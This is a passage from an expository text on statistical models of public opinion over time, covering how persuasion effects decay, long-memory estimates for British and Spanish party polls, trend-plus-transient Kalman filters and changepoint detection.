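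Hill and colleagues put the half-life of an advertisement's effect at about four days, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the decay. An exponential curve, which is how shocks fade in an AR(1), gave a half-life of 11 days. A power curve, which falls fast at first and then more and more slowly, gave 2 days. Both curves leave 5–10% of the initial effect after six weeks, but after seven days about 64% remains on the exponential curve and 28% on the power curve. The power curve fitted the data slightly better. Simpler comparisons between blocks of days, which assumed no curve, also showed a steep fall followed by a long tail.

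In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, advertising had a larger immediate effect than in the presidential race, but the effect had a half-life of only one to two days and there was no sign of a lasting remainder. Few of those races had much early advertising, so the data could easily have missed a lasting remainder. In the 2012 presidential election, the half-life was about three days. Hill and colleagues also used a chart in a study of the Iraq War to estimate that the drop in support for the war after reports of casualties had a half-life of about 30 days.

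These short-lived changes could still affect votes. In county-level results from 2000, advertisements aired the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the preceding six weeks. The survey showed a similar pattern.

Experiments can measure decay more directly, because researchers decide at random who sees a message. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran three online experiments with partisan news and questioned the same people again in later waves. In the first, about 7,400 Americans read an article from Fox News against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. The second and third experiments were about breaking up large technology companies. About 3,800 people read articles in one and about 3,400 watched a video clip in the other, and the researchers invited them back a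 week later. One of the outcomes was how many companies, from a list of nine, each person wanted to break up. The table gives the difference from people who saw food or shopping content:

| Message | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News articles, against | −0.21 | About 0 |
| MSNBC articles, in favour | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News video, against | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| MSNBC video, in favour | +0.49 | +0.23 |

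The MSNBC video kept 47% of its effect after a week, which would be a half-life of 6.5 days if the decay were exponential. The 95% interval for the later effect runs from 0.05 to 0.40 companies, so even if the immediate effect were known exactly, the half-life could be from about two days to nearly four weeks. The effect of the MSNBC articles appeared to grow, though the growth is well within the margin of error, so it has no half-life. In the second wave, 38% of the people in the article experiment and 54% in the video experiment came back. Dropout was not systematically related to which message people had seen, but it made the later estimates less precise.

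The marijuana experiment had a longer follow-up. The Fox News article moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations at first and 0.21 two weeks later, while the MSNBC article had no significant effect in any wave. But these participants chose another article to read in the second week, so the later figure doesn't isolate what remained of the first article's effect.

Two measurements also can't show whether an effect will keep fading. Baum and colleagues cite earlier research in which persuasive effects halved over about ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. This would fit a shock that is partly permanent. In that case, a half-life calculated from the first ten days would badly underestimate the effect that remained later.

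Results like these don't directly show how long a shock lasts in national polls. An experiment measures what remains after a single exposure, but a real event often leads to weeks of coverage. Suppose a campaign runs the same advertisements every day, and the effect of each day's advertising has a half-life of four days. If the effects add up, opinion will settle at a shift about six times as large as the effect of one day's advertising and stay there until the campaign stops. A time-series model would find a persistent change in opinion even though the effect of each message faded quickly. Baum and colleagues tried to test whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, and concluded that a reliable experiment was impractical. It would need more than 12,000 participants, even with only three groups and a second article as persuasive as the first.

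### Why decay can keep slowing down

Hill and colleagues attribute the steep fall and long tail to differences in how people process messages. In their account, most people answer with whatever comes to mind when an interviewer calls, so a message affects them only while they remember it. Some people think about the message when they first see it and store a revised opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message.

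Suppose an event shifts everyone in such a mixture equally, and half the population has φ = 0.5 while the other half has φ = 0.98. After four periods, 49% of the shock remains in average opinion. By then the first group has almost returned to its resting level, so further decay depends on the second group, whose half-life is 34 periods. The shock takes about 34 periods to lose three quarters of its initial size. An analyst who looked only at the first few periods would report a half-life of about 4, while one who started at period 12 would report 34.

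In 1980 the econometrician Clive Granger analyzed the case where people's coefficients are spread continuously between 0 and 1. The share of a common shock that remains after k periods is the average of φ^k across the population. People with low coefficients soon contribute almost nothing, so the average depends increasingly on people with high ones. If enough people have coefficients close to 1, the average eventually decays as a power of k, which statisticians call long memory, even though the shock's effect on each person still fades by a fixed fraction per period.

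Fractional integration is the usual model of long memory. It writes the series as

(1 − L)^d x(t) = ε(t),

where L is an operator that replaces each value with the previous one, so that (1 − L)x(t) means x(t) − x(t − 1). If d is 0 the series is white noise, and if d is 1 it is a random walk. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson (2000), in *Fractional integration methods in political science*, recommend the model because it frees researchers from a "knife-edged" choice between shocks that fade exponentially and shocks that never fade. For any d below 1 shocks eventually disappear, but when d is 0.5 or more they fade so slowly that the variance of the series grows without limit.

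The share of a shock that remains after k periods, s(k), starts at 1 and follows the rule

s(k) = s(k − 1) × (k − 1 + d)/k.

With d = 0.7, the shares of a shock that remain after one to four periods are 0.70, 0.595, 0.536 and 0.495, so half of the shock is gone after about four periods. Three quarters is gone after about 43 periods, and seven eighths after about 430. In a monthly series, these times are four months, three and a half years and 36 years. Each halving takes about ten times as long to reach as the one before because, for large k, the share remaining after k periods is roughly proportional to k^(d − 1), here k^(−0.3).

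| Process | After 4 periods | After 12 | After 43 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) with a half-life of 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.95 | 81% | 54% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Fractional, d = 0.7 | 50% | 36% | 25% | 18% |
| Random walk | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No single half-life describes the fractional series. It loses half of a new shock in about four periods, but takes another 39 to lose half of what is left. An AR(1) chosen to match the first four periods would leave almost nothing of the shock after 43. The AR(1) with φ = 0.95 keeps far too much of the shock in the early periods and too little later.

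A population produces exactly these shares if people's coefficients follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 0.7 and 0.3. In such a population, about 27% of people have a coefficient below 0.5 and about 35% have one above 0.95. A Kalman filter can't represent fractional integration exactly, because it would have to keep track of every past shock. But a sum of several AR(1) components with different half-lives can approximate fractional integration over any limited period.

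### Estimates for British and Spanish parties

Byers, Davidson and Peel (1997), in *Modelling Political Popularity*, applied Granger's result to monthly Gallup polls on support for British parties. In their model, each voter supports a party with probability p, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow an AR(1) process. The AR(1) coefficient is close to 1 for committed voters and close to 0 for floating voters. The model predicts that total support will have long memory. The polls were almost pure fractional noise, whose dynamics are described by d alone. The estimates of d were 0.78 for the Conservatives and 0.73 for Labour.

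A longer series gave slightly lower estimates. Byers, Davidson and Peel (2005), in *The Long Memory Model of Political Support*, used 636 months of Gallup polls from 1948 to 2000 and estimated d at 0.71 for both parties. The standard error for the Conservatives was 0.038, small enough to rule out a random walk within this model. But the 95% interval for d, about 0.63 to 0.78, still means that a shock could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly 22 years to lose three quarters of its size.

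The estimates also varied by period. In polls by the firm MORI, d for the Conservatives was 0.85 from 1979 to 1995 and 0.50 from then until 2005. A d of 0.50 would mean that three quarters of a shock disappears in five months. Estimates fell after 1995 both for the polling firm ICM, which switched to telephone interviews that year, and for MORI, which didn't, so the switch is an unlikely cause. Byers and colleagues suggest that the mix of committed and floating voters may have changed, or that small samples bias the estimates. Researchers also disagree about whether such estimates show long memory or only occasional lasting breaks in the level of support.

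Slowly falling autocorrelations don't establish long memory, because survey error can produce a similar pattern. The textbook *Time series analysis with long memory in view* reports that the autocorrelation of Labour's support in the Gallup polls falls from 0.9 after one month to about 0.2 after 24. The autocorrelation of a plain AR(1) with φ = 0.9 would have fallen to 0.08. But an AR(1) with φ = 0.94, whose half-life is just under a year, would match both figures if survey error accounted for about 4% of the polls' variance, a realistic amount. The two autocorrelations can't distinguish this explanation from long memory, though the full series contains more information.

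The theory predicts the memory of voters' average log-odds, but a poll reports the average of their choices, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Byers, Davidson and Peel (2002), in *Modelling political popularity*, supplied a missing step in the argument and concluded that the polls should still be fractionally integrated. Dolado, Gonzalo and Mayoral (2000), in *Long Range Dependence in Spanish Political Opinion Poll Series*, tested how well one measure approximates the other by simulating 1,000 voters over 600 periods. The average log-odds had an estimated d of 0.70, as the theory predicts. The log-odds of average support still had long memory, but it was weaker, with an estimated d of only 0.44. A d of 0.7 in real polls is therefore weak evidence about how many voters are committed.

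Dolado and colleagues estimated d from 87 quarterly surveys of about 2,500 people each, covering 1978 to 1999. The times in this table follow from their estimates:

| Party | d | Quarters until half of a shock is gone | Until three quarters is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-PP (conservative) | 0.83 | About 28 | About 1,700 |
| PCE-IU (communist-led left) | 0.74 | 6 | About 91 |
| PSOE (socialist) | 0.69 | 4 | 36 |
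| CiU (Catalan) | 0.59 | 2 | 11 |
| PNV (Basque) | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The figure for the conservatives is more than four centuries, but it comes from 22 years of surveys. An estimate of d describes how shocks faded over the period the data cover, and is weak evidence about what happens long afterwards. Estimates from American data are even less precise. For approval of Congress between 1974 and 1993, Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson estimated d at 0.72 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with a random walk.

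Dolado and colleagues interpret the Basque party's low d as a sign that it has many "militants", whose support hardly reacts to news, leaving little persistent movement to observe. Sampling error is a simpler explanation. About 1% of respondents nationally supported the party, and this share had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points across surveys. Simple random samples of 2,500 people would produce a standard deviation of 0.20 points even if support never changed. For the socialists, sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Because the model has no separate term for survey error, the Basque party's d mostly reflects noise that disappears by the next survey, and the persistence of real changes in its support remains unknown.

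## Splitting opinion into a lasting trend and a passing component

The 2022 jump in support for stricter gun laws seems to have partly faded and partly lasted, which fits neither a random walk nor an AR(1). Long memory is one way to describe such a path. Another is to suppose that latent opinion has two parts, a trend component in which shocks are permanent and a transient component in which they fade:

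y(t) = μ(t) + c(t) + e(t)

μ(t) = μ(t − 1) + w(t)

c(t) = φ·c(t − 1) + ε(t).

The trend μ(t) follows a random walk, and the transient component c(t) is an AR(1) process around zero. Latent opinion is their sum, and the poll result y(t) is latent opinion plus survey error e(t).

A six-point trend shock, a six-point transient shock and six points of survey error look identical in the month they happen, but they affect later polls differently. The trend shock raises every later poll by six points on average. With φ = 0.8 and monthly polls, the transient shock raises the next poll by 4.8 points and the poll six months after the shock by 1.6. The survey error doesn't affect any later poll.

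### One surprise, two gains

A single Kalman filter can estimate both components if it has a separate gain for each. Suppose last month's state is known exactly, with the trend at 50% and the transient component at zero. Trend shocks have a variance of 0.09, transient shocks a variance of 1, and survey error a variance of 1. The prediction for this month is 50%, and the poll shows 56%. The filter divides the six-point surprise in proportion to the variances:

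| Source | Variance | Share of the total (2.09) | Points assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shock | 0.09 | 4% | 0.26 |
| Transient shock | 1 | 48% | 2.87 |
| Survey error | 1 | 48% | 2.87 |

The two gains are therefore 0.04 and 0.48, and the estimate of latent opinion rises to 53.1%. The forecast is 52.6% for next month and 50.3% for the distant future. A local level model with a step variance of 1.09 would also put opinion at 53.1% today, but it would forecast that same value for every future date.

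The poll itself contributes nothing to this division. An analyst who had swapped the two variances would have assigned 2.87 points to the trend and 0.26 to the transient component, from the same poll. Only later surveys can move the attribution, and in this example they move it slowly. The table follows the filter's estimate of the trend in two cases, one where the whole shock was permanent and one where it was transient, leaving out any further shocks or survey error:

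| Months after the shock | Polls, permanent shock | Estimated rise in trend | Polls, transient shock | Estimated rise in trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.0 | 0.3 | +6.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | +6.0 | 0.5 | +4.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | +6.0 | 1.2 | +1.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | +6.0 | 2.2 | +0.4 | 0.3 |

After a year of polls at 56%, the filter still attributes most of the rise to the transient component. The monthly trend steps have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so a six-point step would be 20 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, a long run of smaller transient shocks is much more likely than a single trend step that large.

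Part of the delay comes from assuming that the starting state is known, which it rarely is. After the filter has run for several years, its uncertainty about the trend has built up, and the gains settle at 0.19 for the trend and 0.43 for the transient component. The same surprise then raises the estimated trend by 1.1 points immediately and by 3.7 points after a year if the polls stay at 56%. If the shock was transient, the estimated trend is still 0.9 points too high after a year. With a larger trend gain, the filter detects lasting shifts sooner but takes longer to correct its estimate after a transient shock.

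### Why a short series hides the trend

Wlezien's *An essay on 'combined' time series processes* (2000) calls series like this "combined" because they mix shocks that last with shocks that decay. Any permanent part, however small, eventually dominates such a series, because the variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, while the variance of an AR(1) has a ceiling of 1/(1 − φ²), or 2.8 in the worked example.

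The effect is easiest to see in the change between two polls taken some time apart. With the variances above, the change is made up as follows:

| Time between polls | Variance from trend | From transient | From survey error | Trend's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.09 | 1.11 | 2 | 3% |
| 1 year | 1.08 | 5.17 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 years | 5.40 | 5.56 | 2 | 42% |
| 10 years | 10.80 | 5.56 | 2 | 59% |
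| 20 years | 21.60 | 5.56 | 2 | 74% |

An analyst with a year or two of monthly polls would probably conclude that opinion reverts to a fixed mean, while one with 20 years of polls would see mostly a random walk. The short series has too little trend movement to measure, so maximum likelihood will often put the trend variance at zero, as it does in the local level model. Leaving out the trend would hardly reduce the accuracy of a forecast for next month, but it would make the error range of a forecast for ten years ahead far too narrow.

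### Bounces and bumps in presidential campaigns

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on American presidential campaigns. Robert Erikson and Wlezien analysed the polls of the 1996 campaign as a time series in 1999. They distinguish bounces, which fade, from bumps, which last until the vote. In the model, bounces are transient shocks and bumps are trend shocks.

Separating the lasting trend from the passing component within one campaign is difficult because the polls are patchy and noisy. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, report that in one large collection of polls from many countries, about 90% of the last 200 days before an election had no poll. They therefore compare across elections. For a given day, say 200 days before the vote, they regress the final result in each election on its poll figure for that day. They repeat this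 for each later day up to Election Day.

The slope of each regression is the fraction of a poll lead that survives to the vote. At a slope of 1, leads neither grow nor shrink on average, as in a random walk. At a slope of 0.8, a ten-point lead shrinks to eight points on average. The scatter around the line measures changes that the poll could not predict. Wlezien and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data in which polls predict the vote more closely at a slope of 0.8 than at a slope of 1, because leads that shrink by a regular amount are easier to forecast than leads that drift at random.

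Survey error also pulls the slope below 1, but Wlezien and colleagues found that this does little harm to the method, because the error is small compared with how much support varies between parties and elections. A more serious limit is that the method pools elections, so it can describe how leads usually fade but not whether they faded in 1996.

Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, applied this approach to nearly 2,000 national polls from the 15 elections between 1952 and 2008. Polls from the start of the election year barely predicted the result. The leader in mid-April polls, when the likely candidates were known, won 11 of the 15 elections. That is suggestive, but coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. In the last six months, preferences changed only gradually, and events such as debates rarely shifted them dramatically.

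Some of the gradual change in opinion lasted. In slides for a 2016 talk, available from the Atlanta Fed, Wlezien wrote that party conventions matter "quite a lot" and debates hardly at all, while other events have small effects that add up and influence the vote. A trend component with a low step variance would produce small, lasting effects that accumulate in this way. Wlezien also thought that campaigns mostly "deliver" the fundamentals, meaning voters' party loyalties and their judgment of the government's record.

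### Mean reversion against the random walk

If campaigns mostly bring opinion into line with economic and political fundamentals, opinion should return to a level that analysts can predict before the campaign begins. Andrew Gelman gave the example of the 1988 US presidential election in Washington Monthly in 2012. Michael Dukakis led by ten points in the polls, yet informed experts were fairly sure that George Bush would win, because economic and political conditions favoured him. Many commentators have assumed that opinion does not return to a predictable level. Gelman offered 1988 as a counterexample to the forecaster Nate Silver's 2010 statement that in heavily polled races "polling is essentially a random walk".

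Kaplan and colleagues tested mean reversion with surveys of about 86,000 people during the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns. They divided each campaign into 40 to 59 short periods of roughly 600 respondents each, and predicted voting intentions in each period from party identification, ideology, race, sex, age, education, income, region and religiosity. They measured fit by how much these variables reduced the deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) per respondent. The reduction grew from about 0.65 to 0.74 during the 2000 campaign, from 0.75 to 0.88 in 2004, and from 0.60 to 0.80 in 2008. Voters' intentions became easier to predict from their fixed characteristics as the election approached.

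This pattern alone doesn't rule out a random walk. A campaign could have made ideology more important by talking about it, and a different campaign might have done the same for income. To address this objection, Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004), in *What Does “Do Campaigns Matter?” Mean?*, estimated how each characteristic predicted the vote in 1996 and used those weights to predict voting intentions in 2000. If voters were returning to an established pattern, the 1996 weights should have predicted their intentions better as the 2000 election approached, and they did. By the end, the predicted log-odds had to be multiplied by about 0.8 to match the 2000 vote, where 1 would mean that the old weights applied in full.

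Bafumi and colleagues left the remaining 20% unexplained. It could come from characteristics missing from their model or from lasting effects of the campaign. They were replying to the political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Simon Jackman, who had reported that the 2000 campaign persuaded voters as well as activating their existing loyalties. Bafumi and colleagues accepted the data but disputed the interpretation, because persuasion can also move voters towards the candidate they would have been expected to choose, and that movement is part of mean reversion.

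These results support mean reversion over months, but they don't give a value of φ for national opinion. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans begin the year undecided or tempted by the other side, and all of them return to their party by November, individual votes become much more predictable while the national split stays the same. The findings also come from general elections with two well-known candidates and heavy coverage. Kaplan and colleagues expect primaries and less prominent races to be much less stable.

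Random walks and mean reversion can be combined in a trend-plus-transient model, in which opinion returns to a resting level that itself moves. The time scale determines whether opinion looks more like a random walk or mean reversion. With a monthly φ of 0.8, 95% of a transient shock remains after a week, so assuming a random walk adds little error to a forecast made in the last week of a campaign but would add a lot to one made in the summer.

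Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* combines a random walk that connects opinion from day to day with a historical model that predicts where opinion will end up. Its early forecasts are about as accurate as the historical model's, and they improve as polls accumulate.

### The correlation that polls can't reveal

The worked example assumed that trend shocks and transient shocks are unrelated, but a real event could easily cause both. A convention might win over some voters for good and excite others for a few weeks, which would make the two shocks positively correlated. A court ruling might raise the level where opinion will settle, but people may take months to learn what the ruling means. Opinion would then start below that level and catch up, so a positive trend shock would come with a negative transient one.

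In this model, the polls can't show which of these is happening. The following versions all have a trend variance of 0.09, φ = 0.8 and a survey error variance of 1, and they all imply the same correlations between polls at every distance in time:

| Correlation between the shocks | Variance of transient shocks | Average path of opinion after a 0.3-point trend shock |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.62 | Falls 0.8 points, then climbs to 0.3 above its old level |
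| 0 | 1.00 | Rises 0.3 points and stays there |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | Rises 1.0 point, then falls back to 0.3 above its old level |

The polls determine the trend variance, but for the rest they determine only the sum

Var(ε) + (1 + φ)·Cov(w, ε),

which is 1 in all three versions. A higher variance of transient shocks can always offset a more negative covariance. More polls would measure the sum more precisely without separating its terms.

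Economists faced this problem when they split American output into a trend and a business cycle. One method, the unobserved-components model, has the same structure as the model above and usually assumes zero correlation between shocks to the trend and shocks to the cycle. The other, the Beveridge-Nelson decomposition, defines the trend as the long-run forecast of the series, adjusted for average growth. The first method gave a smooth trend with large, long cycles, while the second gave a trend that contained most of the movement in output. Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2003), in *Why Are the Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Components Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, traced the disagreement to the assumption of zero correlation. When they dropped it, the two methods gave identical results.

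In a 2001 draft, Morley and colleagues split quarterly output from 1947 to 1998 into a trend and a cycle. When they fixed the correlation between trend and cycle shocks at zero, trend shocks had a standard deviation of 0.69% and the cycle lasted nearly eight years. When they estimated the correlation instead, it was −0.91, trend shocks had a standard deviation of 1.24%, and the cycle was small and lasted 2.4 years. Allowing a nonzero correlation therefore made recessions look mostly permanent rather than mostly temporary.

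Assuming zero correlation also limited how well the model could fit. In the unrestricted estimates, an unexpected 1% rise in output raised the long-run forecast by about 1.28%, and a model with uncorrelated shocks can't produce a rise above 1%. A likelihood-ratio test rejected zero correlation with a p-value of 0.048, which is only just significant. The confidence interval for the correlation was also fairly wide, so the evidence that it differs from zero is stronger than the evidence that it is −0.91.

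Morley and colleagues could estimate the correlation between trend and cycle shocks because they modeled the cycle as a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two. That provides just enough information to identify the correlation, whereas an AR(1) transient component, the usual choice for opinion, provides too little. Even an estimated correlation doesn't show what causes it. *Trend-Cycle Decomposition*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that trend shocks may affect the cycle or cycle shocks may affect the trend, and that the unrestricted model is consistent with either explanation.

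### What a user can do

An analyst who needs to know where opinion stands now can avoid the problem by using the long-run forecast. Morley and colleagues show that this forecast equals the best estimate of the current trend whatever the correlation, provided the trend is a random walk and the transient component dies out. All three versions in the table therefore give the same current estimates and forecasts once the filter's gains have settled. The model must still be flexible enough to match the data, and the zero-correlation model of output was not.

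The correlation matters more for explaining the past. To estimate how much of the 2022 jump in support for gun laws was permanent, an analyst would smooth the series using later polls, and the resulting split depends on the assumed correlation. It makes sense to repeat the analysis with correlations of, say, −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and report the range. If the permanent share varies from a third to two thirds, the polls aren't enough to determine how much of the jump was permanent.

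Other kinds of data can narrow the range. Repeated interviews with the same people show whether those who changed their minds after an event later changed back. Experiments with several follow-ups can show whether an effect levels off above zero, though only for the message they tested. Economic conditions or party loyalties can help predict a resting level, as in Linzer's forecasts, but questions about moral values rarely have such well-tested predictors.

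Adding a second lag to the transient component is a weaker remedy. It makes the correlation estimable in principle, but if the second coefficient is close to zero, the polls contain almost no information about the correlation. The software will still report an estimate. The downward bias of φ in a short series can also lead the model to assign some slow-fading movement to the trend.

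## Detecting sudden lasting shifts

The trend-plus-transient model can take more than a year to register a large lasting shift, because it assumes that the trend moves only in small steps. Changepoint models assume instead that opinion stays at one level for months or years, then moves to a new one on a single date.

A changepoint, or break, is a date when the level or dynamics of a series shift to a new regime. The simplest kind changes only the level. Suppose monthly support for a policy follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 around a resting level of 50%. If a four-point shock takes support to 54%, we expect it to fall to 53.2% the next month and 52.6% the month after, continuing back towards 50%. A break that raises the resting level to 54% also takes support to 54%, but support then stays near that level, and the effects of later shocks fade towards it.

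Size doesn't distinguish a shock from a break, since a ten-point shock can disappear within months and a two-point break can last for decades. If opinion follows a pure random walk, there is no distinction, because opinion has no resting level and a break is just an unusually large step.

### Finding breaks in a finished series

Retrospective detection looks for breaks in a series that is already complete. The standard method comes from Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*. In its simplest form, the model for the polls is

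y(t) = m(j) + u(t) for every period t in segment j,

where m(j) is the level in segment j and u(t) is everything else. For any set of break dates, the best estimate of each level is the average of the polls in that segment. The method chooses the dates that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the polls and their segment averages.

Suppose eight readings are 50, 49, 51, 50, 54, 55, 53 and 54. With no break, their average is 52 and the squared deviations from it sum to 36. A break after the fourth reading gives averages of 50 and 54 and reduces the sum to 4. A break one reading earlier or later gives a sum of 16.8.

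More breaks can always reduce the sum further, so the analyst needs a penalty for each one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common choice. For T readings it equals T·ln(sum of squares/T) plus ln(T) for every level and break date in the model, and the lowest value wins:

| Breaks | Smallest sum of squares | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

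The BIC selects one break, but it would be infinitely low with seven, because each reading would then be its own segment and the sum of squares would be zero. Analysts therefore set a minimum segment length, which prevents them from detecting any lasting shift or fad shorter than that.

Trying every combination of break dates quickly becomes impractical. Ten years of monthly polls allow about 183 million ways to place five breaks, but they contain only 7,260 possible segments. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, used this fact to speed up the search. Their algorithm first finds the best way to divide each opening stretch of the series with one break. It then adds a final segment to get the best two-break divisions, and continues in the same way. The result is the true minimum, and extra breaks add little computing time.

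Analysts can also choose the number of breaks by testing for one break, then for a second, and stopping when a test finds no more. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that this procedure sometimes stops too early. A test for a single break has trouble detecting two breaks when the second returns the series to its original level, as happens with a fad. They recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and suggest that five is enough for most purposes.

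Only the readings close to a break help to date it, so a longer series doesn't make the estimated date more precise. Bai and Perron proved that the error in the date stays within a fixed number of periods, with high probability, however long the series becomes. Larger breaks are easier to date, and for small ones the usual confidence intervals miss the true date more often than they should. Casini and Perron describe an alternative with more accurate coverage, but its intervals can be as long as the whole series.

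Public opinion also drifts between breaks, and a model with flat segments may represent a steady slope as a series of false breaks. *Finding Jumps in Otherwise Smooth Curves* (Ratkovic and Eng, 2010) addresses this by fitting a smooth curve between jumps, using a modified BIC to decide when to stop adding jumps. The paper applies the method to George W. Bush's approval ratings.

Donald Trump's approval rating seems to fit a similar description. In *The six big events that have dragged down Donald Trump's approval rating*, Morris (2026) ran a Bayesian changepoint detector on the 50+1 polling average and linked the decline to six events. Morris describes a steady downward slope with brief periods of faster decline. However, the dates of the changepoints are weak evidence of what caused them. The 50+1 average comes from a smoothing model, which can make a sudden fall look gradual, and most weeks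 of a presidency include some event that could be matched to a changepoint.

### Detecting a break as it happens

Online detection updates the probability of a break after each new survey. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) do this by tracking the run length, the number of surveys since the last break. Because the timing of the last break is uncertain, the method keeps a probability for every possible run length.

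The analyst has to supply a hazard rate, the probability that a run ends in a given period. If breaks are equally likely in every month and come once in 60 months on average, the hazard rate is 1/60. The analyst also supplies a distribution for the level after a break. Each new survey then leads to the following steps:

1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the new reading is, using only the readings in that run.
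2. Multiply this by the run's previous probability and by 1 minus the hazard rate. This is the weight for the run continuing.
3. For a break just before the survey, multiply the hazard rate by the probability of the reading under the distribution of new levels.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose we know the level is 50% and survey error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Breaks occur once every 60 months on average, and new levels follow a normal distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. This month's survey shows 54%.

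Without a break, a reading of 54% is 2.7 standard errors above the expected value, and its probability density is 0.0076. With a break, the reading reflects both the spread of new levels and survey error, so its standard deviation is √(5² + 1.5²) = 5.2 points and the density is 0.057. The reading is therefore 7.5 times as probable with a break as without one. But the odds of a break this month were only 1 to 59 before the reading, so they are now 7.5 to 59, a probability of 11%.

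If next month's survey also shows 54%, the probability of a break rises to 77%, made up of 74% for a break before the first of the two readings and 3% for one between them. A third reading of 54% raises the probability of a break to 99%. The estimate of opinion, averaged over all the run lengths, is 50.4% after the first reading, 52.9% after the second and 53.8% after the third.

The size of a surprise affects this method differently from a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate by the same fraction of every gap. The table shows the effect of a single reading:

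| Reading | Probability of a break | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1% | 50.0 |
| 54 | 11% | 50.4 |
| 55 | 44% | 52.0 |
| 56 | 88% | 54.9 |

The detector almost ignores a two-point surprise but accepts most of a six-point one. A learner could use the run length as a window that grows while opinion is stable and shrinks after a break. However, if a polling firm's error is larger than the model assumes, a single bad survey can make the learner discard years of relevant data.

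The results also depend on the hazard rate:

| Average time between breaks | Probability after one reading of 54 | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 95% |
| 5 years | 11% | 77% |
| 20 years | 3% | 45% |

A single opinion series rarely has enough breaks to estimate this rate well. Adams and MacKay chose the average gap between breaks themselves in all three of their applications, which covered rock measurements from a well, share prices and mining disasters. They set it to 250 readings for the well and share-price data.

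### Fads recorded as two breaks

Suppose the rise to 54% is a fad that ends after six months. The first six readings are the same as after a lasting shift, so the detector's probability of a shift is the same too. It reaches 77% after two months and 99% after three, and by then the estimate has risen almost all the way to 54%.

When support returns to 50%, the detector has to find a second break. After the first reading of 50%, the probability that support has moved again is only about 9%. After three such readings it is nearly 80%, and the most probable history then contains an upward break followed by a downward one. That history fits the past well, but it came too late for anyone who had to act during the fad.

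If a shorter fad produces two readings of 54% and then one of 50%, the probability of any break falls from 77% to 25%, and the most probable explanation is that both high readings were sampling error. A detector without a transient component can treat a passing change as noise or as two breaks, but it cannot represent a shock that fades.

Adding a transient component lets the model account for fads from the start, but telling a fad from a break still requires waiting for more readings. Suppose fads are four times as common as breaks, both begin with a four-point rise, and a fad fades with φ = 0.8. The first reading of 54% fits both explanations equally well, so if survey error is ruled out, the chance of a break is 20%. If the readings stay at 54%, the chance rises to 52% after three more months and 79% after four. If fads instead kept their full size for six months before ending, those readings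 wouldn't distinguish fads from breaks, and the chance would still be 20%.

Engineers and statisticians who monitor data streams have studied the same problem. They call a run of unusual readings that ends with a return to normal a collective anomaly. *Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes that such a run can be modelled as two ordinary changepoints, one away from the typical pattern and one back. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (Chen and Wu, 2025) extends Adams and MacKay's method to classify each change as temporary or lasting.

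They compared the methods on 1,000 simulated series, each with 1,000 readings, six lasting shifts and a brief departure every 100 readings. Adams and MacKay's detector found 97% of the lasting shifts, but only 29% of the changepoints it reported were real, mostly because it counted brief departures as lasting. Chen and Wu's two versions also found about 97%, and 93–94% of the changepoints they reported were real.

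This improvement depends on knowing how long a temporary change can last. In the simulations, temporary changes lasted one or four readings, and Chen and Wu set the maximum length to four. Accuracy dropped significantly when they set it lower. For hourly data on American internet searches about share prices, they set the maximum to 32 hours and waited for at least 32 more readings before confirming a temporary change. With monthly surveys and fads that last half a year, the same rule would delay a decision by at least six months.

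### How long detection takes in real polls

German party polls give some idea of the delays in practice. In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) applied an online method to 625 polls from April 2020 to January 2023, treating each poll as if it had just come out. They report the estimated date and the detection date of eleven breaks in support for the Christian Democrats and the Greens. The delays range from 13 to 105 days, with a median of 25, even though a new poll appeared every two or three days. A monthly survey would take much longer to supply the same number of readings.

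In spring 2021 the Greens rose quickly. The method dated breaks to 18 March and 21 April, and detected the second on 5 May. It dated the next break to 26 May, three weeks after that detection, when the rise had stopped. After another break dated to 1 August, the Greens were below their 2020 benchmark. An analyst who had treated the level detected in early May as permanent would have been wrong within a month. Like the basic changepoint model, this method assumes constant levels with noise around them, so it could only represent the rise and fall as a series of breaks.

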